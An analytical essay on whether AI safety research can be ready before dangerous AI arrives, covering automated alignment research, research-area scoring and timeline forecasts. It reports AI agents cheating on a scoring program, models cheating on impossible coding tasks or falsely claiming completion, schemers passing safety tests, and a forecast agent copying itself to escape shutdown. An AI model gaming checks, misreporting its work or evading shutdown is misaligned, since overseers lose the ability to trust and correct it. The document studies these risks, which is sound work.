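| Staff grows 21% a year for five more years | Total progress, in years at the 2025 pace | 8.4 | 6.4 |
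| Staff grows 3.3-fold, like funding in 2026 | Pace of progress | 3.3 times | 1.8 times |

Five years of growth are therefore worth 3.4 extra years of research at the 2025 pace if nobody duplicates anyone's work, and 1.4 extra years if λ is 0.5.

Logarithmic returns make growth look even less valuable. If the field had always grown by 21 percent a year, it would have done about 3,250 researcher-years of technical work by 2025. If the problem would take between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years to solve, a constant staff would have a 12 percent chance of solving it in the next five years, compared with 17 percent for a staff that kept growing.

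The last row of the table is the least realistic, because extra money doesn't immediately produce more researchers. Coefficient Giving says that organisations need time to expand, hire and plan, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It recently recommended a grant of more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which had 10 technical staff in the 2025 count. That is more than $3.5 million per person per year at its 2025 size, so much of the money will presumably go on hiring and compute.

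Training new people is partly serial. Suppose a group of ten hires ten more, who take a year to become productive, and training each of them takes up a fifth of an experienced researcher's time. The group loses 24 researcher-months in the first year and then gains ten a month, so it breaks even after 14.4 months. Hiring raises the group's total from 240 researcher-months to 336 if the deadline is two years away, but lowers it from 120 to 96 if the deadline is one year away. AI systems that can do research might avoid this delay, but a group that relies on human recruits has to hire them well before it needs their results. The philosopher Toby Ord has a broader account of when labour is worth most.

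## When AI systems do the safety research

Once a company has an AI system that can do safety research, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, without waiting a year for recruits to become productive. In the model of tests against a deadline, more copies increase the number of tests in progress, as extra staff would. AI may also raise or lower the quality of each test.

Unlike extra staff, AI can shorten some serial work, because it can think and write code faster than a person. In the 24-month project with 6 months of serial work, for example, 4 of those months might be spent thinking and 2 waiting for experiments to run. An unlimited human staff would then need 6 months, while an unlimited number of AI systems that think ten times as fast as people would need 2.4 months.

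Large gains require AI to do nearly everything. If AI does 80 percent of the work ten times faster and people do the rest at their usual speed, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 3.6.

Infinitely fast AI would raise the speedup only from 3.6 to 5. If people also have to check the AI's work, and checking takes a tenth of the time the whole project used to take, the speedup falls from 3.6 to 2.6. Lower quality can cancel the gain entirely. A group that runs 3.6 times as many tests is no better off if each test is only 28 percent as good.

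AI also speeds up capability research, which brings the deadline closer, so which kind of research speeds up first matters a great deal. The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes two scenarios. In the first, AI makes capability research ten times faster in 2030 and safety research ten times faster in 2032. In the second, the dates are swapped. Suppose that at the start of 2030, a dangerous level of AI is 20 years away at the present pace. In the first scenario, it arrives two years later, after two years' worth of safety research. In the second, it arrives late in 2033, after 38 years' worth.

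### Scoring ten research areas

The post's author spent about a week estimating which order is more likely. The author rated five areas of safety research and five of capability research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 is the most favourable to automation. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT rated them too, and the author's ratings counted 5/3 as much as theirs. An area's overall score is the weighted average of its seven ratings.

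Safety research averaged 5.21 and capability research 6.45. Agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent) scored highest, at 7.35, followed by making training and use of models more efficient, at 7.09. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04. The two groups overlap. Better algorithms for pre-training, the main stage of training, scored 5.37 because progress there needs so much compute. That is lower than the scores for interpretability (5.53), tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93) and AI control (5.78), which tries to get safe work out of AI systems that may be hostile.

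The table averages the ratings for each group and shows how much each factor adds to the gap of 1.24.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capability | Effect on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good feedback on whether work succeeded | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Limited by labour rather than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
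| Companies' incentive to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Data to train AI on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |

The feedback and compute factors have the largest effects and nearly cancel out. Without the feedback factor, the gap would shrink to 0.08, so the forecast depends heavily on the claim that safety researchers have more trouble telling whether they have made progress. The gap would grow to 3.2 without the compute factor. The compute factor favours safety research only if extra labour can't easily replace compute in capability research, and the evidence on this is mixed.

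Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that there was a significant chance the AI systems wouldn't be scheming, in which case safety research might speed up about as much as capability research. He also objected that a single average hides the difference between the two cases. The author agreed that a better model would treat them separately, but had already halved the weight on scheming to allow for the uncertainty, and said that dropping the scheming factor wouldn't change the conclusion. The ratings support this, since the gap would still be 0.94 without it.

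Shah's other objection was about how long it takes to measure an AI's abilities. Suppose an AI does well at most tasks that take a week. The obvious way to find out whether a change has improved it is to run it on harder tasks, which takes a long time. Capability researchers will therefore need faster tests or a quick substitute. Safety researchers have never been able to use their obvious test, which is to give an AI enough power to take over and see whether it does, so they already rely on substitutes, many of which are quick.

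The author deferred to Shah on this but asked why capability tasks should be longer. Shah then decided that his point was about feedback rather than task length. He made exceptions for efficiency work, where the AI's abilities stay the same, and for pre-training, where researchers can measure how well a model predicts text. If the other three capability areas had no better feedback than the average safety area, the gap would halve to about 0.6. So Shah's point could matter a lot, but on these ratings it wouldn't reverse the order.

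The author is unsure of both the ratings and the weights, and says that better AI might speed up all ten areas at nearly the same time. The model leaves out how much of the work people can do in parallel, where human decisions hold it up, and whether researchers would move between areas. One reader objected that the capability areas all assume today's kind of language model, and that a new approach might need as much insight as safety research does. The author accepted that the forecast would be much less relevant in that case.

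### How people judge research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), explains why feedback matters so much. If people can tell good work from bad, they can train an AI on their verdicts, or keep adjusting it until its work improves. He divides research according to how people judge it:

- **"Number go up" research** has a precise measure of success, such as how well a model predicts text.
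- **Normal science** has experiments. Researchers still have to interpret the results, but an interpretation makes predictions that they can test. Mathematical proof can also help.
- **Conceptual research** has only thinking and arguing, as in philosophy or futurism.

Carlsmith argues that people have a good record of judging normal science but a weak record of judging conceptual research, where disagreements can last indefinitely. Safety research includes both, along with number-go-up work such as reducing a model's sycophancy score. Most interpretability is normal science, while deciding whether a mass of evidence shows that a system is safe is at least partly conceptual.

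Theoretical work isn't necessarily conceptual in this sense. Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, made predictions that people could test. Soares used general relativity to argue that alignment needs long stretches of serial thought. On Carlsmith's division, an AI might be able to do even that kind of work if experiments can check the answer.

His plan is to automate empirical work first, then use huge amounts of it to find better ways of judging conceptual work. Automated researchers could test, for example, whether a debate between two AI systems helps people reach the right answer, or whether interpretability can show when an AI is trying to mislead. The goal is an AI that safely does all kinds of alignment research as well as the best human experts. This should be easier to build than a safe superintelligence, and it could help with the work that remains to build one.

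Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that reaching this stage won't take major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If it does, people will have to make those advances largely by themselves. He also worries that alignment is a young field with little material to train an AI on, and that developers may not devote enough time, compute or effort to it. Even if automation works, he thinks extra time would still be extremely valuable during a period of very fast AI progress.

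One commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that capability research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment. Developers can ultimately check progress in capabilities against something objective, such as revenue, and can try again after a failure. For alignment, they have only human judgement, which may be wrong. The commenter may be right, but the concern applies mainly to the conceptual part of alignment research, since experiments can safely expose many smaller failures.

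### When the AI has a score to improve

In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents did number-go-up safety research. They tried to fix ten failures in small language models:

- sycophancy
- giving in to jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output
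- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, meaning claims that the source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty.

Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read a shared survey of the literature, picked a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submitted it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read one another's results and build on them. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test data.

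On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new result − old result) / (perfect result − old result)

The agents tried to raise the share of possible improvement their methods achieved, averaged over three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which rewards improving all of them. A method that achieves half the possible improvement on each of two benchmarks scores 50 percent. One that achieves 90 percent on the first and 10 percent on the second scores 30 percent, and one that leaves either benchmark unimproved scores zero. The scoring program also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

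The agents made progress on all ten failures. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Agents that worked with only one benchmark didn't find methods that carried over.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years of experience, to propose methods for seven of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. At about $4 an hour per agent, those hours cost $128 for a team of five, not counting chips, compared with up to $1,200 for a human idea.

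This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas. They submitted 30 ideas, or about four per failure, while the agents tested roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates how good the chosen method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise in their scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the chosen method would look about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

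So the agents' advantage may come from testing ideas faster rather than having better ones. They didn't search very widely, since 98 percent of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach. But giving them a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, which suggests that people's research taste may add little on problems like these once testing is fast.

A monitor caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

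In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5, the weaker model, trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version of Opus scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix.

The study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, but "well-characterized alignment failures" would be more accurate, because each failure already had several public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. They expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time. Each test would then take much longer, and alignment might improve more slowly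 than capability.

### When the AI has only a question

Most open questions in safety research have no ready-made score for judging an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. For each question, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for model usage, and a separate budget for chips. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

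One question, which is close to safety research, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer matches what it was built for. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and both reviewers clearly rejected them.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem they met. Twelve of the study's collaborators had filled in a survey beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered its question about likely failures expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

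The agents lacked judgement. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours after weak tests, and spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that nothing would work. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and they left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

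Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. But the study covers only two papers, and the reviewers had their own ideas about how to answer the questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably.

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a better model can't explain the different results. The results fit Carlsmith's view that AI does best where feedback is good, since Chen's agents got a score after every training run. But the tasks also differed in difficulty. Chen's agents only had to improve a small model, which is much easier than writing a paper good enough for a top conference. Stronger models than Opus 4.8 already exist, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

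David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, has estimated when people will be able to hand over more of this work to AI. In his middle case, by mid-2027 AI can complete tasks that take a person about a week. People could then delegate open-ended experimental work, but not a full research project. If progress is faster, and the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 90 days, researchers would be managing mostly or entirely AI systems by then.

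### Errors that nobody notices

The flaws in the agents' papers were easy for experts to see. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, worry about flaws that experts would miss. They assume that the AI systems doing the research aren't scheming, and argue that the research could still lead a company to release a dangerous system. The argument has six steps:

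1. Each generation of AI helps people study the next. The final product is a safety assessment, an estimate of the chance that the next generation is scheming. To justify a release, the estimate has to be both low and accurate.
2. Producing the estimate requires judgements that people make badly. Nobody can safely give an AI real power and watch what it does, so researchers have to decide how much their experiments reveal about that situation. They also have to combine many findings that rest on the same assumptions.
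3. The assessment will therefore contain systematic errors that nobody notices, whether people or AI systems produce it.
4. AI makes such errors harder to notice. Training an AI to win human approval removes the mistakes people catch and leaves the ones they don't. AI can also make mistakes no person would make, produce more work than people can check, and use arguments they can't follow. Its errors may be more alike too, because copies of a model share the same blind spots.
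5. Other sciences correct their errors by trying again. Here, the error might come to light only after a company has released the dangerous system.
6. AI systems therefore have to make these judgements reliably the first time, and human approval isn't a good enough signal to train them on.

Errors in combining evidence could make a conclusion badly wrong even if every individual result is correct. Suppose there is an even chance that an AI is scheming, and it passes ten tests. A harmless AI would pass them all, and a schemer would have a 50 percent chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, the chance that the AI is scheming falls to 0.1 percent. But suppose all ten tests rest on one assumption that has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and a schemer would pass them all if the assumption is wrong. Then the chance of scheming falls only to 17 percent.

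The fourth step has the least evidence. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29 percent of the time. But they say that people can currently catch many such errors fairly easily. Nobody has yet compared how often reviewers miss errors in AI research and in human research of similar difficulty. Such a comparison would be hard for the judgements that matter most, because nobody knows the right answers.

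They see two possible solutions. One is to train AI on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. The other is scalable oversight, which includes breaking a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Carlsmith wants to use automated empirical research to improve these methods. The disagreement is mostly about how much that would help. Experiments can test a method on questions that experts can answer and other people can't, but someone still has to judge whether the method would work on questions that even experts can't answer.

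### When automation narrows the gap

Automation leaves safety research better prepared at the deadline only if it speeds up safety research more than it speeds up the deadline's approach. Suppose AI makes capability research a times as fast and safety research b times as fast. A share h of present progress in capabilities comes from adding more chips, which AI research doesn't speed up. The condition is then

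b > h + (1 − h) × a.

If half of capability progress comes from research (h = 0.5) and AI makes that research five times as fast (a = 5), a deadline 60 months away arrives in 20. If AI also makes safety research 3.6 times as fast, safety researchers do 72 months' worth of work by then, compared with 60 without automation. Safety research can therefore gain even if AI speeds up capability research more. But if all capability progress came from research, the deadline would arrive in 12 months, and safety researchers would have done only 43 months' worth of work.

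The result also depends on how much of the safety work is conceptual. Keep the 20-month deadline, and suppose that 60 percent of the work is empirical and AI does it ten times faster. If people do the other 40 percent without any help, the overall speedup is only 2.2. They get through 43 months' worth of work, so automation has left them worse off. Even infinitely fast empirical work would bring them to only 50. But if AI also doubles the speed of conceptual work, they reach 77, and a speedup of about one and a half times would be enough to break even. (This assumes that people whose work AI takes over can move to conceptual questions. Many might not be suited to them.)

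The discussion so far has assumed that the amount of safety work needed stays the same. But the extra work of making AI safe, which Cotton-Barratt and others call the "safety tax", could change as AI becomes more capable. Suppose each generation of AI needs twice as much safety work as the last and arrives in half the time. Safety research then has to become four times as fast with each generation. If AI only triples the speed of research each time, a field that can just keep up today will complete 75 percent of the work needed for the next generation, 56 percent for the one after that, and 42 percent for the third. If old methods carry over well enough that each generation needs no more new work than the last, tripling the speed is more than enough.

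Companies can also influence the order. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* suggests that they could spend a month using each new model for safety research before using it to improve capabilities, or promise a fixed share of their compute to automated safety research. Its author is most enthusiastic about building tools for automated safety research now, but admits that these tools might also speed up capability research.

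Another suggestion is to turn more safety problems into number-go-up research. Raising the feedback rating of every safety area by one point would shrink the gap in the scoring model by 0.29, or almost a quarter. But a precise score is useless if it measures the wrong thing, and agents that can test 150 methods in two days will find any weakness in it sooner than people would. Chen's agents also depended on benchmarks that people had built for known failures. To build a benchmark for a failure that has never happened, someone must first do the conceptual work of predicting it.

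## Forecasting whether safety research will be ready in time

Nobody knows when the safety research will be ready, or when AI will become dangerous enough to need it. The simplest way to forecast readiness is to treat both dates as uncertain and estimate the probability that the research will be ready first.

### Two uncertain dates

Let S be the date on which safety research is ready and A the date on which the AI that needs it arrives. Suppose both follow normal distributions (bell curves), with medians μS and μA and standard deviations σS and σA. If the two dates are jointly normal, the gap between them is normal too, and the chance that the research is ready first is

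P(S < A) = Φ((μA − μS) / √(σS² + σA² − 2ρσSσA))

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The correlation ρ lies between −1 and 1, and is zero if the dates are independent, meaning that learning one would not change the forecast for the other.

A calculation of this kind in a 2022 forum post used a median date of 2037 for solving alignment, with a standard deviation of 10 years. The median came from a meeting of fourteen people in London that summer. They drew their AGI timelines on a whiteboard and then tried to do the same for alignment, which very few of them had thought about before. The few who gave dates put the solution about 15 years away. The standard deviation did not come from the meeting, and a footnote describes the curve as only an illustration.

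The post based its AGI date on a question on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, about "weakly general" AI, which has to pass four tests, including a text-based Turing test. It calculated a 58.73 percent chance that alignment would be solved before AGI arrived. That figure is too precise for a calculation based on a handful of guesses.

The figure may also have been out of date within months. *AI safety and timelines*, a Metaculus essay from April 2022, gives the platform's median for such a system as 2037, which had fallen from 2043 while the essay was being written. If both medians are 2037, the formula gives 50 percent, and a long tail of late AGI dates would raise that towards the post's figure. But by the end of October the median was 2028. With that date and a standard deviation of 5 years, the formula gives 21 percent.

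The post then adjusted the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. It averaged published estimates from 24 people to get 28.73 percent, and assumed that a solution to alignment would work 90 percent of the time. Taken at face value, these numbers give a risk of 28.73 × (1 − 0.5873 × 0.9), or about 13.5 percent. However, as the post admits, many of the estimates already allowed for safety research, so the calculation counts the benefit of that research twice. Rohin Shah also pointed out that one of his estimates, which the post had used, was for a very specific scenario.

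### Reworking the forecast

Metaculus has a stricter question about the first general AI system, which also requires the system to have robotic skills. In July 2026 the median forecast was October 2032. Assuming a standard deviation of 5 years for the AGI date and using the London forecast for safety, the chance that safety comes first is Φ(−4.2/11.2), or about 35 percent, if the dates are independent. It is about 31 percent if their correlation is 0.5.

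By October 2026, the Metaculus median had moved to November 2030, which lowers the two figures to 29 and 24 percent. In 2025 it had moved the other way, from July 2032 in August (Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, 2020) to June 2033 in October.

Other forecasters expect AGI much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, reports a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Its definition of AGI is demanding, requiring AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

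| Source of the AGI date | Median | Safety first, if independent | Safety first, with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, August 2025 | July 2032 | 34% | 30% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | June 2033 | 38% | 34% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | 35% | 31% |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | November 2030 | 29% | 24% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | 88% | 93% |

Some AI companies expect earlier deadlines. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists when their leaders expect to automate AI research fully, and one of the dates is March 2028. The London forecast gives only a 4 percent chance of solving alignment between October 2026 and March 2028. So even if views of safety research stay the same, the choice of deadline can change the estimated chance of solving alignment in time from 4 percent to about 90 percent.

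Bell curves fit these dates badly. The 2022 forecast put a 15 percent chance on solving alignment by October 2026, which has already passed. The AGI forecast is lopsided. Its middle half runs from March 2028 to October 2036, so late dates are more likely than a bell curve allows. Removing past dates from the safety forecast lowers the chance of being ready in time, while using a lopsided curve that matches the Metaculus range raises it. The two corrections happen to roughly cancel, so the estimate stays at about 29 percent.

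A worse problem is that whenever the median is behind schedule, someone who knows less about safety research gets a more hopeful forecast. If the standard deviation for safety were 20 years instead of 10, the probability would rise from 29 to 38 percent, because any very wide distribution pushes it towards 50 percent.

### Why the dates may be correlated

One reader of the 2022 post asked whether the dates could plausibly be independent. Someone replying on the post's behalf agreed that the dates might interact in many ways, and said the calculation was meant only to show that one could be made.

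Several things would move the date safety research is ready and the date it is needed in the same direction. AI systems that can do research would speed up both capability and safety work, and a boom in AI brings money and people to both. Safety findings can also be used in capability research. Some safety work can't start until researchers have models capable enough to study, so a delay in those models would delay that work too.

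If safety research is expected to be ready after AGI arrives, a positive correlation between the two dates lowers the chance of being ready in time. Safety research gets ahead only if it goes unusually well or AGI is unusually slow, and correlation makes it less likely that one date shifts without the other. If safety research is expected to be ready first, as in the last row of the table, correlation raises the chance.

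The correlation could be negative, since a race might bring AGI closer while drawing people and chips away from safety. With a correlation of −0.5 and the October 2026 median, the chance of being ready is 32 percent. One coefficient can't represent all of these effects, and a policy that postponed AGI could move one date far more than the other.

### Two models of the race

A structural model derives the dates from what moves them. In Gooen and Shovelain's second model, a group wants to ensure that the world reaches the safety threshold before the AGI threshold. Let F and G be the safety and capability research still needed. The group produces f units of safety research a year and leaks g units of capability research, while everyone else produces f₀ and g₀. The thresholds are F/(f + f₀) and G/(g + g₀) years away, so safety comes first if

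f + f₀ > (F/G) × (g + g₀)

Suppose F/G is 10, and everyone else produces 10 units of safety research and 20 units of capability research a year. The group must produce more than 190 units of safety research a year even if it leaks no capability research. If it produces 250, it must leak fewer than 6 units, or about one for every 42 units of safety research. This limit is stricter than the one for every ten allowed under the simple rule for a single project, because the group also has to make up for everyone else's capability research.

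Gooen and Shovelain found their own example depressing but saw some reasons for hope. Leaks matter only if they reach whoever ends up building AGI, so safety groups could share sensitive findings among themselves. The thresholds might also be closer together than people expect.

The model assumes that research rates are constant and that the group's work doesn't affect anyone else's. Both assumptions would fail if research were automated. One commenter also questioned the idea of two separate thresholds, arguing that researchers might find a way to turn any sufficiently capable AI into a safe one. The commenter wouldn't rule out 20 very good mathematician-philosophers doing so in 20 years. But using that method would still take AGI-level capabilities, so people would be able to build a dangerous AI before they could build a safe one. Safety would then depend on whether a careful group gets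 those capabilities first and can keep them secret for long enough.

The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) is broader. It maps the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI, and how they depend on one another, using software that can take probability estimates. It builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah.

The part about safety research lists three ways to avoid a misaligned AI that can do almost all economically relevant information work. People might never build such an AI, they might correct problems as they go, or they might work out how to align it beforehand. The two-date calculation covers only the third.

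The most developed example is iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person works with AI assistants, developers train a new AI to imitate the whole team, and the process repeats with the new AI as the assistant. In the model, this approach succeeds only if

- the research is finished before the AI arrives;
- the resulting AI is competitive in training cost, running cost and ability; and
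- every AI that scores best on the training objective is at least trying to do what its overseer wants.

The research's finishing date depends on investment and chance. The forecast also allows for a "fire alarm", a warning that dangerous AI is near, which might bring in more resources. If an approach has a 29 percent chance of being finished in time, and its success also depends on two other conditions that each have a 50 percent chance, it has about a 7 percent chance of succeeding, assuming all three are independent. A forecast that considers only the finishing date can therefore be much too optimistic about any particular approach.

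The modellers warned that this part was much less finished than the rest and that they were particularly unsure how to think about research timelines. For many approaches, they couldn't tell what success would look like or how partial success would help. Interpretability was especially hard to model because it contributes to several approaches, while the model gives each approach its own path. The results feed into the outcomes in *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, so these gaps affect the model's final estimates of risk.

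The modellers asked researchers to state their chances of success by given dates, with and without extra funding. One researcher, who studies how to align an AI built like the human brain, replied that the timing mattered less to his work than whether AI would be built that way at all. One of the modellers agreed that calendar time is often the wrong unit.

### How long hard problems stay open

Forecasters can also look at how long similar problems have taken to solve, without modelling the research itself. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports data from the research group AI Impacts on conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. The group collected the conjectures in 2014 and updated their status in 2020.

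Averaging only the solved conjectures would underestimate how long conjectures take to solve, so AI Impacts used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which also counts the unsolved ones for as long as they have been open. Suppose mathematicians solved one conjecture after 10 years and another after 50, and two others are still open at ages 20 and 80. The estimated share still open falls to 3/4 at 10 years. Only two conjectures are known to have stayed open for as long as 50 years, and one of those was solved then, so the estimate falls to 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5 percent.

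The real data fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. This implies a hazard rate of about 0.6 percent a year, or a 6 percent chance of a solution in ten years. If solving alignment were like proving a notable conjecture, the chance of solving it before the date Metaculus forecast for AGI as of October 2026 would be about 5 percent, compared with 29 percent from the London forecast.

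Bergal lists several biases. People may remember old conjectures more if somebody solved them, which makes the estimated half-life too short. But problems also become famous because they are hard, which makes the estimate too long for ordinary problems. The far end of the curve rests on few data points because few of the conjectures have stayed open that long.

This reference class fits precisely stated theoretical problems that good researchers have already failed to solve. Christiano's search for an algorithm that makes a model report what it knows, even in the worst case, comes fairly close. The class is a poor fit for work that improves gradually, such as training models to resist jailbreaks. It also differs from AI safety in that funding for work on a famous conjecture can't triple in a year.

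The historical rate may no longer apply even to mathematics. In August 2026, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by an unreleased model, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. If AI raised the hazard rate tenfold, the chance of solving a notable conjecture within ten years would rise from 6 percent to 45 percent. However, in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao cautioned that AI was having "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" and was good at finding the easy problems on long lists. Unlike mathematical proofs, much of the conceptual work in alignment also cannot be checked.

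Someone who doubts every reference class can instead base a forecast on how many years alignment has gone unsolved, using Davidson's formula for trials with an unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule is the version of the formula that gives the first trial a 50 percent chance. If each year since 2010 counts as a trial, the rule gives a 37 percent chance of solving alignment in the next ten years. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy calls that 50 percent starting point "implausibly high" for AGI, and it seems at least as implausible for alignment. Giving the first trial a 1 in 100 chance lowers the forecast to 8 percent. The forecast depends mostly on the starting point because there have been only 16 failures.

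A reader of the 2022 post suggested that a better reference class would be past government research grants that were about as applied, mathematical and well-funded as alignment research. Using it would require finding out how each project turned out and how correlated successes were within a subfield. The data would be more useful for forecasting a single research agenda than the whole field.

### Forecasts of safety milestones

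Metaculus has asked forecasters directly about readiness in *Will the control problem be solved*. In November 2025, the median of 212 forecasters was a 1 percent chance of a solution before weak AGI. The mean was 4.5 percent, so some forecasters gave much higher numbers. The forecast had been 10 percent in April 2022, according to the essay on Metaculus.

The 1 percent isn't directly comparable with the 29 percent above. Weak AGI is an earlier deadline (the median forecast in October 2026 was September 2027), and solving the control problem may require more than the London group had in mind. Still, the gap is a reason to distrust the London forecast, since 212 people considered this exact question and the London date came from a few people who had hardly thought about it.

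A tiny prediction market, *Will AGI create a consensus among experts*, gave a 35 percent chance in October 2025 that leading AI researchers and AI systems would agree on a clear plan for safe development. But the market's creator will judge this a year after AGI arrives, mainly by asking three leading AIs. A plan could come too late by then, and the AIs could be wrong about it.

Other platform forecasts predict research output. The 2022 essay reports that 560 safety papers were published in the year to January 2022, and that forecasters expected an average of at least twice that annual rate over five years. Their ten-year forecast implied that the field would later slow down, which the essay calls implausible. It suggests that researchers would probably change their terminology and that the search terms would miss their papers.

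Few forecasts about safety research have resolved. Steinhardt's robustness contest is the clearest case, and its results are now several years old. The State of AI Report, which investors produce, graded ten of its own 2025 predictions and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its unresolved safety predictions include the theft of a leading model's weights and an agent copying itself to escape a shutdown, which would be informative about danger but are not research results.

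The same is true of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026. Its experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. They answered many questions under particular scenarios of AI progress, which made it possible to partly isolate the risk due to rapid progress. A survey could do the same for safety research by asking forecasters to estimate the risk with and without a particular result.

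### What "solved" means

All these calculations depend on when alignment is solved, and people disagree about what that means. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article itself argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. If Garriga-Alonso is right, the date may already have passed. Most forecasters on Metaculus, however, think it will almost certainly come too late.

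The 2022 post suggested asking 15 recognised experts how sure they were that a proposal would make advanced AI good for humanity, provided nobody misused it. Alignment would count as solved if their average confidence reached a threshold of 75, 85 or 95 percent. This gives the question a definite answer, but the answer depends on the threshold, since an average of 80 percent would meet only the lowest. The panel could also be confident and wrong. Baig and colleagues found that safety researchers don't agree much even about which small projects are worth doing.

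Readiness comes in degrees, so "solved" may also be the wrong kind of target. Gan's scenario requires 4.05 units of safety knowledge. A field that reached 3.5 by the deadline would face 1.7 times the target hazard. The two-date formula counts that field as a failure, the same as one that had achieved nothing.

The usual reply is that forecasters can choose measurable milestones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives an example from medicine. Some philanthropists want to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. The post turns this goal into a question about whether the rate of colds will halve by 2040, and an AI forecasting system gave that outcome a 7 percent chance. Its forecast came with a warning that the United States doesn't routinely measure how many people have colds, so even this more precise question might be impossible to settle.

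The *Long list of AI questions* deals with vagueness by defining terms within each question. For example, it counts progress on one coding benchmark as stalled if the best score improves by less than 2 percent in four years. A similarly exact safety question could ask whether an outside tester will find, by the end of 2028, that some method halves the rate of dangerous actions in a leading model released after the method was published.

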